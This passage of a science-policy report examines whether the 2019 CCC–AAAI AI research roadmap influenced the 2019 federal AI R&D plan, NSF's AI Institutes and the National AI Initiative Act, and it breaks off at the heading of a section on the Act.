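# The Influence of the CCC–AAAI AI Roadmap on NSF's AI Institutes and Federal AI Policy

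## What did the roadmap ask for, and what part did the government play in making it?

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, which two American computing organizations published in August 2019, set 20-year research goals for artificial intelligence (AI). It asked the federal government to pay for national research centers, shared data and computing, and a larger trained workforce. Between June 2019 and January 2021, the White House issued a new AI research plan, the National Science Foundation began funding a network of AI institutes, and Congress enacted a national AI law. All three resemble parts of the roadmap, but it is harder to tell whether the roadmap helped bring them about, partly because federal officials were involved in it from the start.

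The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. Its computing division is the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is a standing committee of the Computing Research Association that gathers researchers in workshops and turns their ideas into proposals for funders. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. The CCC approached AAAI's leaders about a roadmap, and two of them, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell University, chaired the effort.

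### From announcement to final text

The CCC announced the project on September 20, 2018, in *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by staff member Wright (2018), and promised a finished text for spring 2019. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) describes the three workshops that followed. The first, on November 14–15, 2018, covered "integrated intelligence", meaning ways to combine separate AI skills into broader systems. The second, on January 8–9, 2019, covered interaction between people and AI systems, and the third, on January 17–18, covered learning methods that are robust, need little data and track their own uncertainty. The 91 researchers who took part came from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. They wrote milestones for five, ten and fifteen years ahead and discussed federal funding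 programs.

On January 28, Gil and Selman presented interim results to more than 500 people at a town hall during AAAI's annual conference. The recommendations were still general. Their slides, *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), proposed an open national AI platform, new funding programs, broader AI education and more work on policy and ethics. Gil and Selman also wanted larger projects and sustained funding, but their recommendation slides did not propose national research centers.

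The centers appear in the draft executive summary, which the CCC posted on March 13, 2019. In it, Gil and Selman (2019) set out most of the final structure, but without budgets or staff numbers. They described the proposed national laboratories as "government organizations", a phrase that does not appear in the final recommendations. The CCC circulated a full draft for comment on May 13. The final text is dated August 6, and Wright (2019) announced it on August 7 in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released*.

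At the town hall, Gil and Selman expected to finish the roadmap in April, but it took four months longer. The delay matters to any claim that the roadmap influenced the White House's updated research plan, because only the roadmap's summary and draft were public when the White House released the plan on June 21.

### What Gil and Selman recommended

The roadmap argued that technology companies had datasets, specialized computers and engineering staffs that no academic department could match, and that professors were leaving to work with these resources. It also argued that because companies mostly pursue near-term products, long-term questions would go unanswered unless someone equipped academic researchers for larger experiments. At the town hall, Gil and Selman pointed to physics and astronomy, where whole communities share instruments such as the Large Hadron Collider and the Hubble telescope.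 The chapter of recommendations, which the Computing Community Consortium also published separately, cited a German commitment of 3 billion euros and Chinese plans for at least four AI centers at $50 million a year each, plus a national laboratory at $1 billion a year.

The roadmap's main proposal was a "National AI Infrastructure" with four connected parts. One part, open platforms and resources, would give researchers shared datasets, software, computing and test facilities, all under open licenses. These would include an Open Knowledge Network, a public counterpart to the huge databases of facts about people, places and products that companies such as Google keep to themselves. Another part, community-driven challenges, would be a sequence of competitions whose rules researchers would revise as the field advanced. It was modeled on RoboCup, the robot soccer league, which changes its rules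 each year to push research forward. Gil and Selman thought that one-off contests with million-dollar prizes tended to produce solutions that did not carry over to other problems.

The other two parts were new institutions, and here the final text has figures.

| | National AI Research Center | Mission-driven AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Long-term research on one broad theme, such as trustworthy AI | AI for one public need, developed in a real setting such as a hospital or school |
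| Money | About $100 million a year | About $100 million a year for AI research, with a separate operating budget |
| Duration | At least ten years | Several decades |
| Researchers | 100 full-time faculty and 50 visiting fellows | 50 permanent researchers and 50 visitors from the centers |
| Engineers | 200 | 100 to 200 |
| Others | 500 students | 100 subject experts and staff |

A single center would cost at least $1 billion over its first decade. The yearly budget comes to roughly $118,000 per person, including computing, so the total is high mainly because each center would have 850 people. Most academic AI projects of the time supported two or three professors. Gil and Selman listed the closest American examples, including the privately funded Allen Institute for AI, which had more than 40 senior researchers and 60 support staff. They noted that all were far smaller than the proposed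 centers and that none joined several universities. Each proposed center would have a small core of universities and many affiliates, including community colleges and schools. It would also be unusual in having 200 engineers to build and maintain the large systems that professors and students have neither the time nor the training to keep running.

Gil and Selman found no existing AI example for the laboratories, so they turned to other sciences. One model was the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford, with a budget above $430 million a year. They imagined "AI-ready" hospitals whose record systems would let researchers test tools with consenting patients, as well as instrumented homes and schools.

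A second group of recommendations concerned the workforce. Gil and Selman wanted AI curricula from primary school to graduate school, with ethics taught at every level, and fellowships and career grants to keep young researchers in universities. They asked for programs to bring underrepresented groups into AI, and for courses combining AI with fields such as law and economics. Community colleges and retraining programs would supply engineers and technicians. They also wanted NSF and other agencies to expand their existing grants for basic AI research, and insisted that none of the new money come out of those grants.

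### Federal officials as partners

The government was both a sponsor of the roadmap and its intended reader. Wright announced the project as "in support of the Administrations' efforts in this area". It was meant to produce a report that would "effectively inform future federal priorities", including investment in AI research. Wright also said that CISE was supporting the work and that Henry Kautz, who ran the CISE division responsible for AI, was helping to coordinate it with the CCC.

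NSF funding also connected the roadmap to the government. Gil and Selman acknowledge two NSF grants, with the usual disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily NSF's, and the CCC itself depends on NSF funding. According to the Computing Community Consortium's July 2018 slides, *Introduction to the CCC and the CCC Council*, leaders at CISE and in the research community worried in the mid-2000s that computer science had failed to unite around exciting goals. NSF then issued a formal call for proposals for a consortium to help the field do so, and the Computing Research Association won it in 2006. Mackoul (2026), in *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*, reports that NSF has renewed its support through 2030.

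The CCC and NSF were in close contact. According to the 2018 slides, the CCC's executive committee held a teleconference with NSF every two weeks, and "agency initiated" workshops were one of the CCC's regular formats. Researchers who proposed a workshop were warned against involving the "customer" too little, a term that included possible funding agencies. Staff also moved between the two bodies. Erwin Gianchandani became the CCC's first full-time director in 2010, and by 2018 he was the second-ranking official at CISE. The CCC's overview slides from September 2019 trace its AI work back to 2016, when the White House also sought its help, asking it to lead one of four AI workshops (Computing Community Consortium, 2019).

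The town hall slides make the overlap of people visible. Gil and Selman included a chart of national leadership in AI with six officials on it, five of them labeled as NSF:

- France Córdova, NSF's director, co-chaired the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior federal research officials that the White House had set up in 2018.
- Lynne Parker was assistant director for AI at the White House science office, a post that Jim Kurose had held before her.
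- Kurose and Gianchandani co-chaired a federal subcommittee on machine learning and AI.
- Kautz co-chaired the interagency working group on AI with Jeff Alstott of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

That last group was updating the national AI research plan at the time. Kautz was therefore helping to coordinate the outside advice while co-leading the federal update it might affect. Gil and Selman told their audience about the update and listed "guidance for funding agencies and Congress" as an objective of their own work.

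None of this means that NSF wrote the roadmap. The workshop lists include a researcher from the US Naval Research Laboratory but nobody from NSF, even though Wright had promised that federal representatives would take part. The project's web page, the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, does list government and "the agencies" among those who gave feedback. Peter Harsha, the Computing Research Association's director of government affairs, attended all three workshops. Selman presented the exercise as a way for researchers to keep the initiative. He said at the town hall that if they did not address AI's challenges, "others will and might force things on us that we actually don't like", as VentureBeat reported when the summary came out.

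Close ties between the government and the roadmap made it easy for ideas to pass in both directions. A later match between the roadmap and federal programs could therefore reflect the roadmap's influence on the government or the reverse.

### The robotics precedent

Wright compared the new project to a robotics roadmap that the CCC had sponsored a decade earlier. She wrote that the earlier roadmap "helped to launch" the National Robotics Initiative, a research program run by four federal agencies. The CCC's 2018 slides list the steps. Roboticists held four meetings in the summer of 2008 and published their roadmap in May 2009, and long discussions with agencies followed. In the summer of 2010 the White House science office directed all agencies to include robotics in their 2012 budgets, and in June 2011 President Obama announced the initiative.

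Within days of the robotics initiative's launch, Farnam Jahanian, the head of CISE, wrote to computing researchers that the initiative "is based on a definitive report" and named the roadmap (Gianchandani, 2011, *CISE AD Issues Letter to the Community on Robotics Initiative*). Tom Kalil, a White House official, credited researchers, such as those in the CCC, and agency program managers with developing the vision together (Gianchandani, 2011, *Robotics Research a Pillar of New $500M Advanced Manufacturing Partnership*). The White House announced $70 million for the program, while NSF's call for proposals, posted the same day, listed $40 to $50 million for the first year.

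In the CCC's own accounts, Wright (2016) called the initiative "a direct result" of the roadmap, while the wording two years later was that the roadmap "helped to launch" it. The later wording fits the record better, given Kalil's version and the White House directive that came between the roadmap and the initiative. Jahanian also had an interest in the CCC's success, since CISE paid for it. Still, he was in charge of the new program and named the roadmap as the document behind it in the week it began, which is strong evidence by the standards of science policy. The CCC's comparable slide on AI, from September 2019, ends with the draft roadmap and "Several DC Meetings".

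### Tests of influence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the AI roadmap changed what the government did. One is timing. A federal document completed before March 13, 2019 could not have drawn on the published summary, and one completed before August could have drawn only on earlier versions or on private conversation. Kautz's double role makes private conversation a real possibility, so an early date makes influence less likely but does not rule it out.

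A citation is the clearest evidence of influence, and Jahanian's letter shows how explicit one can be. The lack of a citation is weaker evidence that there was no influence, because officials can use an idea without naming its source.

A feature shared by the roadmap and a later program is stronger evidence of influence when it is more distinctive. In June 2018, five months before the first workshop, the Select Committee on AI had already discussed giving priority to AI research, opening federal data and computing to researchers, and training more researchers. A later program with those broad aims could have come from that meeting as easily as from the roadmap. If a program included ten-year commitments of $100 million a year, or 200 staff engineers at one center, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation. Even specific proposals need to be checked for earlier federal origins. For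 the Open Knowledge Network, for example, Gil and Selman drew on the report of a federal workshop held in October 2017.

Insiders can supply what the documents leave out, especially about meetings and drafts. But their accounts call for some skepticism, because the CCC has an interest in showing its funder results, and NSF officials in showing that the money was well spent.

Federal AI research would probably have grown somewhat without the roadmap. The White House was already telling agencies in its budget guidance to invest in AI research before Gil and Selman held their town hall, and Michael Kratsios, then the acting head of the White House science office, had spoken in 2018 of the need for "very strong signaling" to the agencies. If the roadmap had an effect, it would therefore be on the form, size or timing of what the government did.

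## Did the roadmap shape the 2019 national AI research plan?

The roadmap had little effect on the 2019 national AI research plan, which lists priorities for the federal agencies that fund AI research. The Trump administration released the plan on June 21, 2019, as an update to the Obama administration's October 2016 version. Only four of the 133 notes in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) refer to the roadmap project, and only one of those supports a specific research priority. Officials drew more heavily on comments that AAAI (2018) had sent them before the first roadmap workshop.

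### How officials made the plan

Michael Kratsios, the president's technology policy adviser, wrote in the plan's opening letter that the administration had ordered the update in August 2018. In September, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public whether to revise or replace the seven strategies in the 2016 plan. Nearly 50 researchers, companies, societies and others replied. Agencies that fund AI research made their own assessments, and three interagency groups, including the one Kautz co-chaired, reviewed all the input.

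According to the Computing Research Association's *CCC Response to NITRD* (2018), the CCC told officials about the roadmap and offered the work in progress as input to this process. In a *Joint Society Response* (2018), AAAI, the Computing Research Association and two other societies endorsed the CCC's comments and said they hoped officials would find the roadmap, "once complete, a valuable input".

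The final roadmap came too late to shape the plan, but officials had the March summary, which the plan links to in a note. The plan also mentions a conference workshop held in May and gives a count of self-driving car companies "as of May 2019", so officials were still writing it that month. They therefore had time to use the summary, including its proposal for national research centers, but the plan does not include that proposal.

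The plan's writers must have known about the roadmap project, because their team of 22 officials included Kautz, Lynne Parker and three others from Gil and Selman's town hall chart. NSF supplied four members, more than any other agency.

### Where the plan cites the roadmap

The 2019 plan reprints the 2016 text of the original seven strategies with minor edits and puts new material on them in shaded boxes, so it is easy to see what officials added.

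The box for Strategy 1, on long-term research, has the most citations to AAAI and the CCC. Note 25 cites AAAI's October 2018 comments, submitted by Gil. It supports first a statement that recent advances in machine learning took decades of research, and then a call for large investments in shared resources and infrastructure, described as necessary for understanding human intelligence.

That second sentence is the closest the plan comes to the roadmap's "National AI Infrastructure", but its source is AAAI's comments, not the roadmap. AAAI submitted them on October 26, 2018, 19 days before the first roadmap workshop. Gil was already arguing for shared infrastructure before the idea was worked out in detail at the workshops.

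Note 28 cites the roadmap's web page, one of four sources for a sentence about the sustained effort needed to reach "general-purpose AI", meaning systems as flexible and versatile as human intelligence across many kinds of tasks. The other three are a 2016 report from Stanford University's long-running study of AI, the 2018 AI Index and a Microsoft research page. The 2019 plan takes its definition of general-purpose AI almost word for word from the 2016 plan, which had already made it a long-term goal. The roadmap thus added support for an existing goal.

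Note 30 is the best evidence that the roadmap influenced the plan's content. It leads to the page for the third workshop and is the only source for a sentence naming three research needs:

- machine learning systems that keep learning and learn through interaction;
- a better understanding of the connection between perception and attention;
- ways to build learned models into broader reasoning systems.

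The 2016 plan had already called for systems that learn interactively from experience and from people, so the first need was partly familiar, but the other two are more specific. The note links to an event page instead of a finished report, so someone who had followed the workshop may have suggested it. That could have been Kautz, who was helping to coordinate the roadmap, though nothing in the plan identifies who wrote the sentence. Even here the influence was modest, since in its next sentence the plan called for research in eight other areas of AI, from planning to language processing, and attached no money to any of them.

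Note 31 cites an older CCC report, from a 2016 workshop on AI for social good. The report and an OpenAI analysis of computing power support a sentence about the broad consensus for investing in data quality, new hardware and software, and security. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) had already cited presentations from that workshop. The note is evidence of the CCC's longer relationship with the government and has no connection to the 2019 roadmap.

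The 2019 plan names the roadmap in its main text only under Strategy 2, which covers collaboration between people and AI. It mentions that the CCC held a workshop on human-AI interaction as part of the roadmap, with notes linking to the March summary and the workshop's page. The next sentence describes a separate CCC task force on technology and human performance. Both sentences belong to a list of conferences, workshops and journal issues that the plan uses to show growing interest in the subject. The plan does not adopt or even describe any of the roadmap's recommendations.

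The updates to Strategies 3 to 6 cite neither the roadmap nor AAAI's comments. The omission is most telling in Strategy 5, on shared data and testing environments, because it overlaps heavily with the roadmap's proposal for open platforms. That update calls for a national effort to "study and invest in shared computational resources", but it draws mainly on President Trump's executive order of February 11, 2019, issued a month before the roadmap's summary. The order directed agencies to open more data to AI researchers and to give AI projects priority on high-performance computers.

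The plan cites AAAI's comments again in Strategy 7, on the workforce. Strategy 8, on partnerships with companies and other organizations, cites two CCC papers on university-industry relations, one from 2016 and one from March 2019, neither of which was part of the roadmap.

### AAAI's comments left a clearer mark

AAAI's president and past president prepared the society's comments with its government relations committee. The comments never mention the CCC's roadmap. The plan's writers cited the comments three times and repeated some of AAAI's wording, sometimes with a citation and sometimes without.

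| AAAI's comments, October 2018 | The plan, June 2019 | Source cited in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Many decades of research were needed for the technologies to mature" | "required decades of research for the technologies and applications to mature" | The comments |
| "significant investments in shared resources and infrastructure" | "significant investments in shared resources and infrastructure" | The comments |
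| "significant pull of academic research and teaching expertise" | "strong pull on academic research and teaching talent" | The comments |
| "struggling to keep up with the explosive growth in student enrollment" | "struggling to keep pace with the explosive growth in student interest" | Computing Research Association reports and another study |
| "feed the nation's pipeline of AI researchers" | "feed the Nation's pipeline of AI researchers" | A project on AI in schools |
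| "existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields" | "existing practices in safety engineering in other fields" | None |

Six close matches, three of them with a citation, show that somebody on the writing team worked from AAAI's text. Because the last three rows have no citation, counting citations understates how much the writers used it. They could have used the roadmap without credit too, but the roadmap's most distinctive proposals do not appear in the plan under any wording.

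Officials adopted more of AAAI's description of the problem than of its remedies. AAAI argued that research under existing funding programs was unlikely to explain intelligent behavior, and that work across several disciplines and institutions needed special programs with large, sustained budgets. It praised earlier NSF programs of this kind but complained that their momentum lasted only a few years. It also wanted Congress to give agencies more money for AI research. The 2019 plan has general language about long-term commitment, but it neither creates such programs nor includes a funding request to Congress. Officials had deliberately limited it to research priorities.

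Besides Gil's involvement, the comments and the roadmap share several ideas. AAAI listed "meaningful interactions" between people and AI, common knowledge, and robust systems as research challenges, and all three became roadmap themes. AAAI also doubted the value of prize competitions, which it thought mostly rewarded teams that already had resources, and the roadmap later raised similar doubts. The claim that Gil and her colleagues influenced the plan is therefore well supported. It is harder to credit the roadmap itself, because AAAI was answering a public request and could have sent the same comments if the CCC had never begun a roadmap.

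The CCC made no larger claim. Three days after the plan's release, Wright (2019), in *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, wrote that public responses had informed the plan, and she linked to the CCC's response. She mentioned the roadmap only at the end, where she pointed readers to the draft and said a final version would follow that summer. The CCC had been quick to claim credit for the National Robotics Initiative, so its restraint here is evidence against a large effect.

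### Most of the plan dates from 2016

Seven of the eight strategies in the 2019 plan come from the 2016 version. Several members of the public and agencies endorsed each one, and nobody asked the government to remove any. The eighth is new, but officials attributed it to the many public responses that called for closer work with the private sector.

Kratsios also wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments". It sets expectations for the range of federal AI research and leaves agencies to choose their own projects. A plan this general had little room for the roadmap's most specific ideas, such as a center with 200 engineers. Their absence shows that the roadmap did not change the plan, but it does not show that officials had rejected the ideas for use elsewhere.

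The 2016 plan may have influenced the roadmap more than the roadmap influenced the 2019 plan. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in 2016 that "detailed roadmaps should be developed" to address gaps in AI's capabilities, without naming who should write them. The 2019 plan repeats the sentence. Gil and Selman, in the roadmap text published by the Computing Community Consortium, described their work as consistent with the 2016 strategies and as an extension with more specific recommendations. The roadmap was therefore at least partly a response to existing federal policy.

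Several of the roadmap's general arguments also appear in the 2016 plan. That plan called for federal funding of research that companies were unlikely to fund, as well as shared datasets and testing environments and a larger supply of AI researchers. Parker co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 plan while running the NSF division that Kautz later led. The simplest explanation for these ideas appearing in both the roadmap and the 2019 plan is that both drew on the 2016 plan.

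### The plans after 2019

The Biden administration's 2023 update kept the eight strategies, with some changes in wording, and added a ninth on international cooperation. Shared data, workforce training and long-term research all remained, but each had been in the plan from the beginning, so the roadmap cannot be credited with their continued inclusion.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration began work on replacing the 2023 update, and NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked how to rewrite it. The new plan would cover three to five years, according to NITRD's *90 FR 17835* (2025), far fewer than the roadmap's 20. But officials kept the original reason for federal funding. Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that they wanted to focus on research that industry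 was unlikely to pursue because it might not bring "immediate commercial returns".

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) again saw a chance to influence the plan. In its *Call for Input* (2025), it announced that it would submit comments and urged other computing researchers to do the same. In *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, acknowledged the limits of such advice, observing that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration".

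The replacement may still be unfinished. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, August 2026) reported that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, which may be the replacement.

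## Did the roadmap lead to NSF's AI Institutes?

NSF would probably have created its AI Institutes without the roadmap, though the roadmap may have influenced some of the research topics that NSF suggested for them. In March 2019, only five days after the CCC posted the roadmap's summary, NSF told Congress that it was planning a new "center-scale" AI program. In August, Gil and Selman asked for national AI research centers that would each join several universities, and two months later NSF invited proposals for institutes of the same general kind. That resemblance suggests some influence, but the institutes were a small fraction of the size that Gil and Selman wanted.

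### The first institutes

NSF posted its first solicitation, or formal call for proposals, on October 8, 2019. The solicitation, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), offered two kinds of award. Planning grants of up to $500,000 would give teams up to two years to prepare an institute on any AI topic. Full institutes would receive $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, with a limit of $4 million a year. NSF expected to make about eight planning grants and fund up to six institutes, for a total of up to $124 million.

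Four agencies joined NSF as partners: the Department of Agriculture's National Institute of Food and Agriculture, the science and technology arm of the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Every full proposal had to focus on at least one of six themes: trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, agriculture and food, education, chemistry, or physics. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, by NSF program officials Donlon and Hwa (2019), told applicants that the agency had looked for themes where researchers were ready to respond and partners had committed money.

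NSF wanted the institutes to combine basic AI research with work on problems in a field such as farming or chemistry. Each would have one lead organization and several others, and each needed plans for training students and for passing its results to companies and policymakers. Funding for each year would depend on a satisfactory review of the year before.

NSF announced the winners in August 2020, in a press release that the CCC reposted. NSF funded five institutes at $20 million each, according to *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (Wright, 2020). The University of Oklahoma led one on weather and climate, the University of Texas at Austin one on machine learning, the University of Colorado Boulder one on classroom learning, the University of Illinois one on chemistry, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology one on physics. The Department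 of Agriculture funded two more with $40 million, one on food systems led by the University of California, Davis, and one on farming led by Illinois. Together the two agencies committed $140 million over five years.

### Did NSF cite the roadmap?

NSF's solicitation for the institutes did not name the roadmap, the CCC or AAAI. The closest it came was a sentence, used twice, that described the 2019 plan as "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community". Even so, the CCC's strongest claim about the institutes came in April 2020, when Douglas (2020) wrote in *CCC @ AAAS 2020* that the roadmap's impact was already visible because NSF had cited it in the solicitation.

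"Visioning" is the CCC's usual word for its workshops, so NSF may well have had the roadmap in mind. It is unclear whether NSF linked the phrase to the roadmap on its website. If it did, Douglas was right in a narrow sense, but NSF would have credited the roadmap with informing the 2019 plan, not the institutes. NSF presented the institutes as a way to carry out the plan's first strategy, on long-term research, which dates from 2016.

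The CCC did not make the claim when the solicitation came out. Wright (2019) reported the solicitation that day in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!* and described the roadmap and its proposed centers, but did not mention a citation.

NSF officials had other chances to credit the roadmap. In their November 2019 webinar, Donlon and Hwa presented the plan's first strategy and NSF's May 29 meeting with potential partners as the background to the program. Two weeks later, Gianchandani (2019), in *NSF/CISE*, presented the institutes to the CCC's council. He was acting head of CISE and had once run the CCC, so he had reason to please his audience. His slides list the 2019 plan, the president's AI order and a White House budget memo among CISE's priorities but do not mention the roadmap, though he may have mentioned it aloud.

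NSF's next budget request, for fiscal 2021, covers the institutes in a chapter titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In it, the agency tied its AI goals to the 2019 plan and again did not mention the roadmap. In 2011, by contrast, the head of CISE had openly credited the robotics roadmap.

### What NSF decided before the roadmap was public

NSF's *FY 2020 Budget Request to Congress* is dated March 18, 2019. In the chapter *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, NSF announced "AI Frontiers, a new center-scale activity" that would cover basic AI research, uses of AI in science and in sectors such as agriculture, workforce training, and access to data and computing. NSF later wanted much the same mixture from the institutes and launched them in the same budget year, so AI Frontiers was almost certainly an early version of the institutes program.

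Agencies spend months preparing a budget request and clearing it with the White House, so NSF had almost certainly settled on a center-scale program before the CCC posted the roadmap's summary on March 13. The summary also gave no budgets or staff numbers, so NSF could not have taken a detailed design from it.

The researchers behind the roadmap could still have influenced NSF earlier, through AAAI's October 2018 comments, the January town hall or conversations with Kautz. These contacts may have strengthened NSF's interest in larger AI projects. But NSF had little need for outsiders to suggest a center, because it already funded several.

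In the same chapter, NSF listed the roadmap project, then still under way, among five CCC efforts that "resonate with" its planned investments. A page earlier, it had written that recommendations in a 2016 National Academies report on advanced computing "have led to new programs". NSF was thus willing to credit outside advice that it had acted on. Its weaker wording about the roadmap fits the order of events, since NSF was already planning AI Frontiers while Gil and Selman were still writing it.

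NSF's existing centers also provided a model for the institutes' size. CISE was spending $5 million a year on the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which studies intelligence, and NSF had committed $10 million over five years to a multi-university Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. In late March 2019, Jim Kurose, who then ran CISE, told the Computing Research Association and the CCC that NSF also had programs for institutes in data science and quantum research (Kurose, 2019, *NSF/CISE*). He did not list any AI institutes, although NSF had announced AI Frontiers nine days before the date on his slides.

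Kurose also described how CISE set priorities. The CCC's workshops and papers were one source of advice, along with National Academies studies, advisory committees, outside reviewers and visits to universities and companies. CISE then weighed this advice against the wishes of Congress, the White House and the rest of NSF. A CCC roadmap was therefore one of the normal inputs to NSF's planning.

### From center-scale to institutes

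NSF made its more detailed decisions between March and October, when the roadmap's summary and then its full draft were public. On May 29, 16 days after the CCC released the draft, NSF held a meeting "to envision National AI R&D Institutes". Kurose (2019) reported in *National Science Foundation Investments in AI* that about 75 people came, roughly 50 from the government, 20 from companies and six from foundations and other non-profits. He gave no figure for university researchers, the group behind the roadmap. The meeting seems to have been mainly for organizations that might help pay for institutes.

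Kurose listed the reasons for having institutes. AI's problems were too broad for small teams, and some needed years of steady funding. Institutes could also train researchers and move inventions into industry more quickly. Gil and Selman had made all these arguments, but so had many others.

The phrase "living labs" looks like a more specific link, but NSF could easily have arrived at it independently. Kurose wanted institutes to have "living labs", and the final roadmap uses "living laboratories" for its AI-ready homes and hospitals. However, Kurose had already used the phrase in March for a different NSF program, and it does not appear in the roadmap's March summary.

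Kurose presented these plans on June 28 to a working group of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, published his slides after a public records request. By the time he spoke, NSF was "envisioning up to $20M over 5 years" for each institute and planned to launch the first ones in fiscal 2020. It was also talking to the departments of Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture, all of which became partners in October. NSF had therefore nearly settled the size of the institutes more than five weeks before the final roadmap came out.

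### How the institutes compare with the proposed centers

| | National AI Research Center, as proposed | AI Institute, first solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $100 million | Up to $4 million |
| Duration | At least ten years | Four to five years |
| Total budget | At least $1 billion | $16 million to $20 million |
| Organization | Several universities with affiliates | Several organizations under one lead |
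| Staff | 100 faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 engineers and 500 students | No set numbers, but a manager and a management team |
| Subject | One broad AI theme | Basic AI research, usually tied to a field of use |
| Shared data and software | A main purpose | Encouraged |

A center would have had 25 times the yearly budget of the largest institute and lasted twice as long, so its total budget would have been at least 50 times as large. At the roadmap's cost per person, the institute's $4 million a year would support 34 people, compared with 850 at a center. Gianchandani expected the whole institutes program to cost about $200 million over six years, which would fund one center for two years.

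The roadmap's design and NSF's match only in their least distinctive features. Both brought several universities together for long-term research and training, but NSF had already done that with earlier centers. NSF's design has none of the roadmap's unusual features, such as the ten-year commitment and the 200 engineers. It also puts less emphasis on problems common across AI. Gil and Selman gave a "Center on AI Trust and Responsibility" as an example, whereas NSF's first institute for trustworthy AI was an Oklahoma institute that studies weather, climate and coastal hazards. Partner agencies with their own missions had more reason to fund that kind of work.

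On the day of the solicitation, Wright acknowledged that the institutes were smaller than the roadmap's centers, calling them "considerably less ambitious." She found this unsurprising given the budget, but thought the institutes "could represent a down-payment" on the research capacity the country needed.

The budget figures support her first point. For fiscal 2020 the administration proposed to cut CISE to $883 million, about 8 percent below its 2018 level, while raising its AI spending to $309 million. One full-size center would have taken nearly a third of that AI money. Gil and Selman opposed cutting existing grants, and without such cuts NSF would have needed a much larger appropriation to build even one center. The institutes were still big by NSF's standards. CISE's average research grant in 2018 lasted about three years and paid about $199,000 a year, a twentieth of what an institute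 could receive.

### Where the roadmap may have mattered

The research topics are better evidence of influence. NSF suggested "the principled integration of AI components into more robust system architectures" as one new priority an institute might pursue. In their March summary, Gil and Selman had called for "principled combination of modular skills and capabilities", the first item under integrated intelligence. NSF next suggested research on collaboration between people and AI, another of the roadmap's main subjects.

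Two topics in NSF's machine learning theme also appear in Gil and Selman's January slides. NSF asked whether researchers could combine symbols, which older AI systems used to represent knowledge, with the lists of numbers that neural networks use. It also asked how systems could learn causes and not just correlations.

Kautz is the obvious link, because Donlon and Hwa worked in the division he led while he helped coordinate the roadmap. But many AI researchers were discussing these questions in 2019, and NSF's staff would have known them from grant proposals. NSF also offered the topics as possibilities that applicants could ignore. The parallels make some influence on the solicitation plausible, but they do not help explain why NSF created the program.

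The roadmap could also have helped by showing that researchers were ready for larger projects, which was one of NSF's criteria for choosing themes. None of the officials who explained the program in 2019 said they had used the roadmap this way.

### More institutes, but not bigger ones

NSF went on to fund more institutes of about the same size, although larger ones might have been expected if the first were a down-payment. On the day it announced the first awards, the agency issued a second solicitation, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020), for about eight more institutes at a total of $128 million to $160 million, or again $16 million to $20 million each. Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel joined as funders, and NSF repeated its sentence about visioning activities. Human-AI interaction, a major subject of the roadmap, became a separate theme, though it had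 also come up at the May 2019 meeting.

The new rules moved the program further from the roadmap's idea of concentrating people and equipment in a few places. NSF limited each organization to leading two proposals and wanted institutes spread across the country to develop "new centers of AI leadership". In a later round of seven institutes, NSF added IBM and the Departments of Education and Defense as partners. Sharing the cost helped the program grow but also gave more organizations influence over what the institutes would study.

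In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The institutes' subjects included mental health, new materials and drug development. Because the total also covers the hub, the average is at most $20 million per institute, the same as in 2020 and worth less after inflation. The University of California, Davis, runs the hub, called NSF AIVO, which grew out of a 2022 pilot and serves the whole network. AIVO counted 29 institutes after that round.

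At $20 million each, 29 institutes would cost $580 million, a little over half the ten-year budget of one proposed center. The program has come closer to the roadmap's scale only in total funding, which is divided among many separate teams. The first awards were for five years, so those institutes could reach the roadmap's ten-year minimum only if their funders renewed them.

NSF has since started a separate program that is closer to the shared platforms the roadmap also proposed. In 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will give more researchers access to computing and data. It described the program as a response to a July 2026 report by Kratsios, who was by then director of the White House science office.

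## Did the roadmap influence the National AI Initiative Act?

The roadmap probably had a small influence on the National AI Initiative Act, the AI research law enacted in January 2021. The best evidence is a March 2020 statement in which the Computing Research Association (2020), the CCC's parent body, thanked the House science committee for consulting widely on the bill, including by taking "input from community-led research roadmapping efforts". But most of the Act's main provisions have a more direct source than the roadmap. The NSF funding figure matches the agency's own budget request, and the institutes closely follow a program NSF had already started.

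### What the Act does

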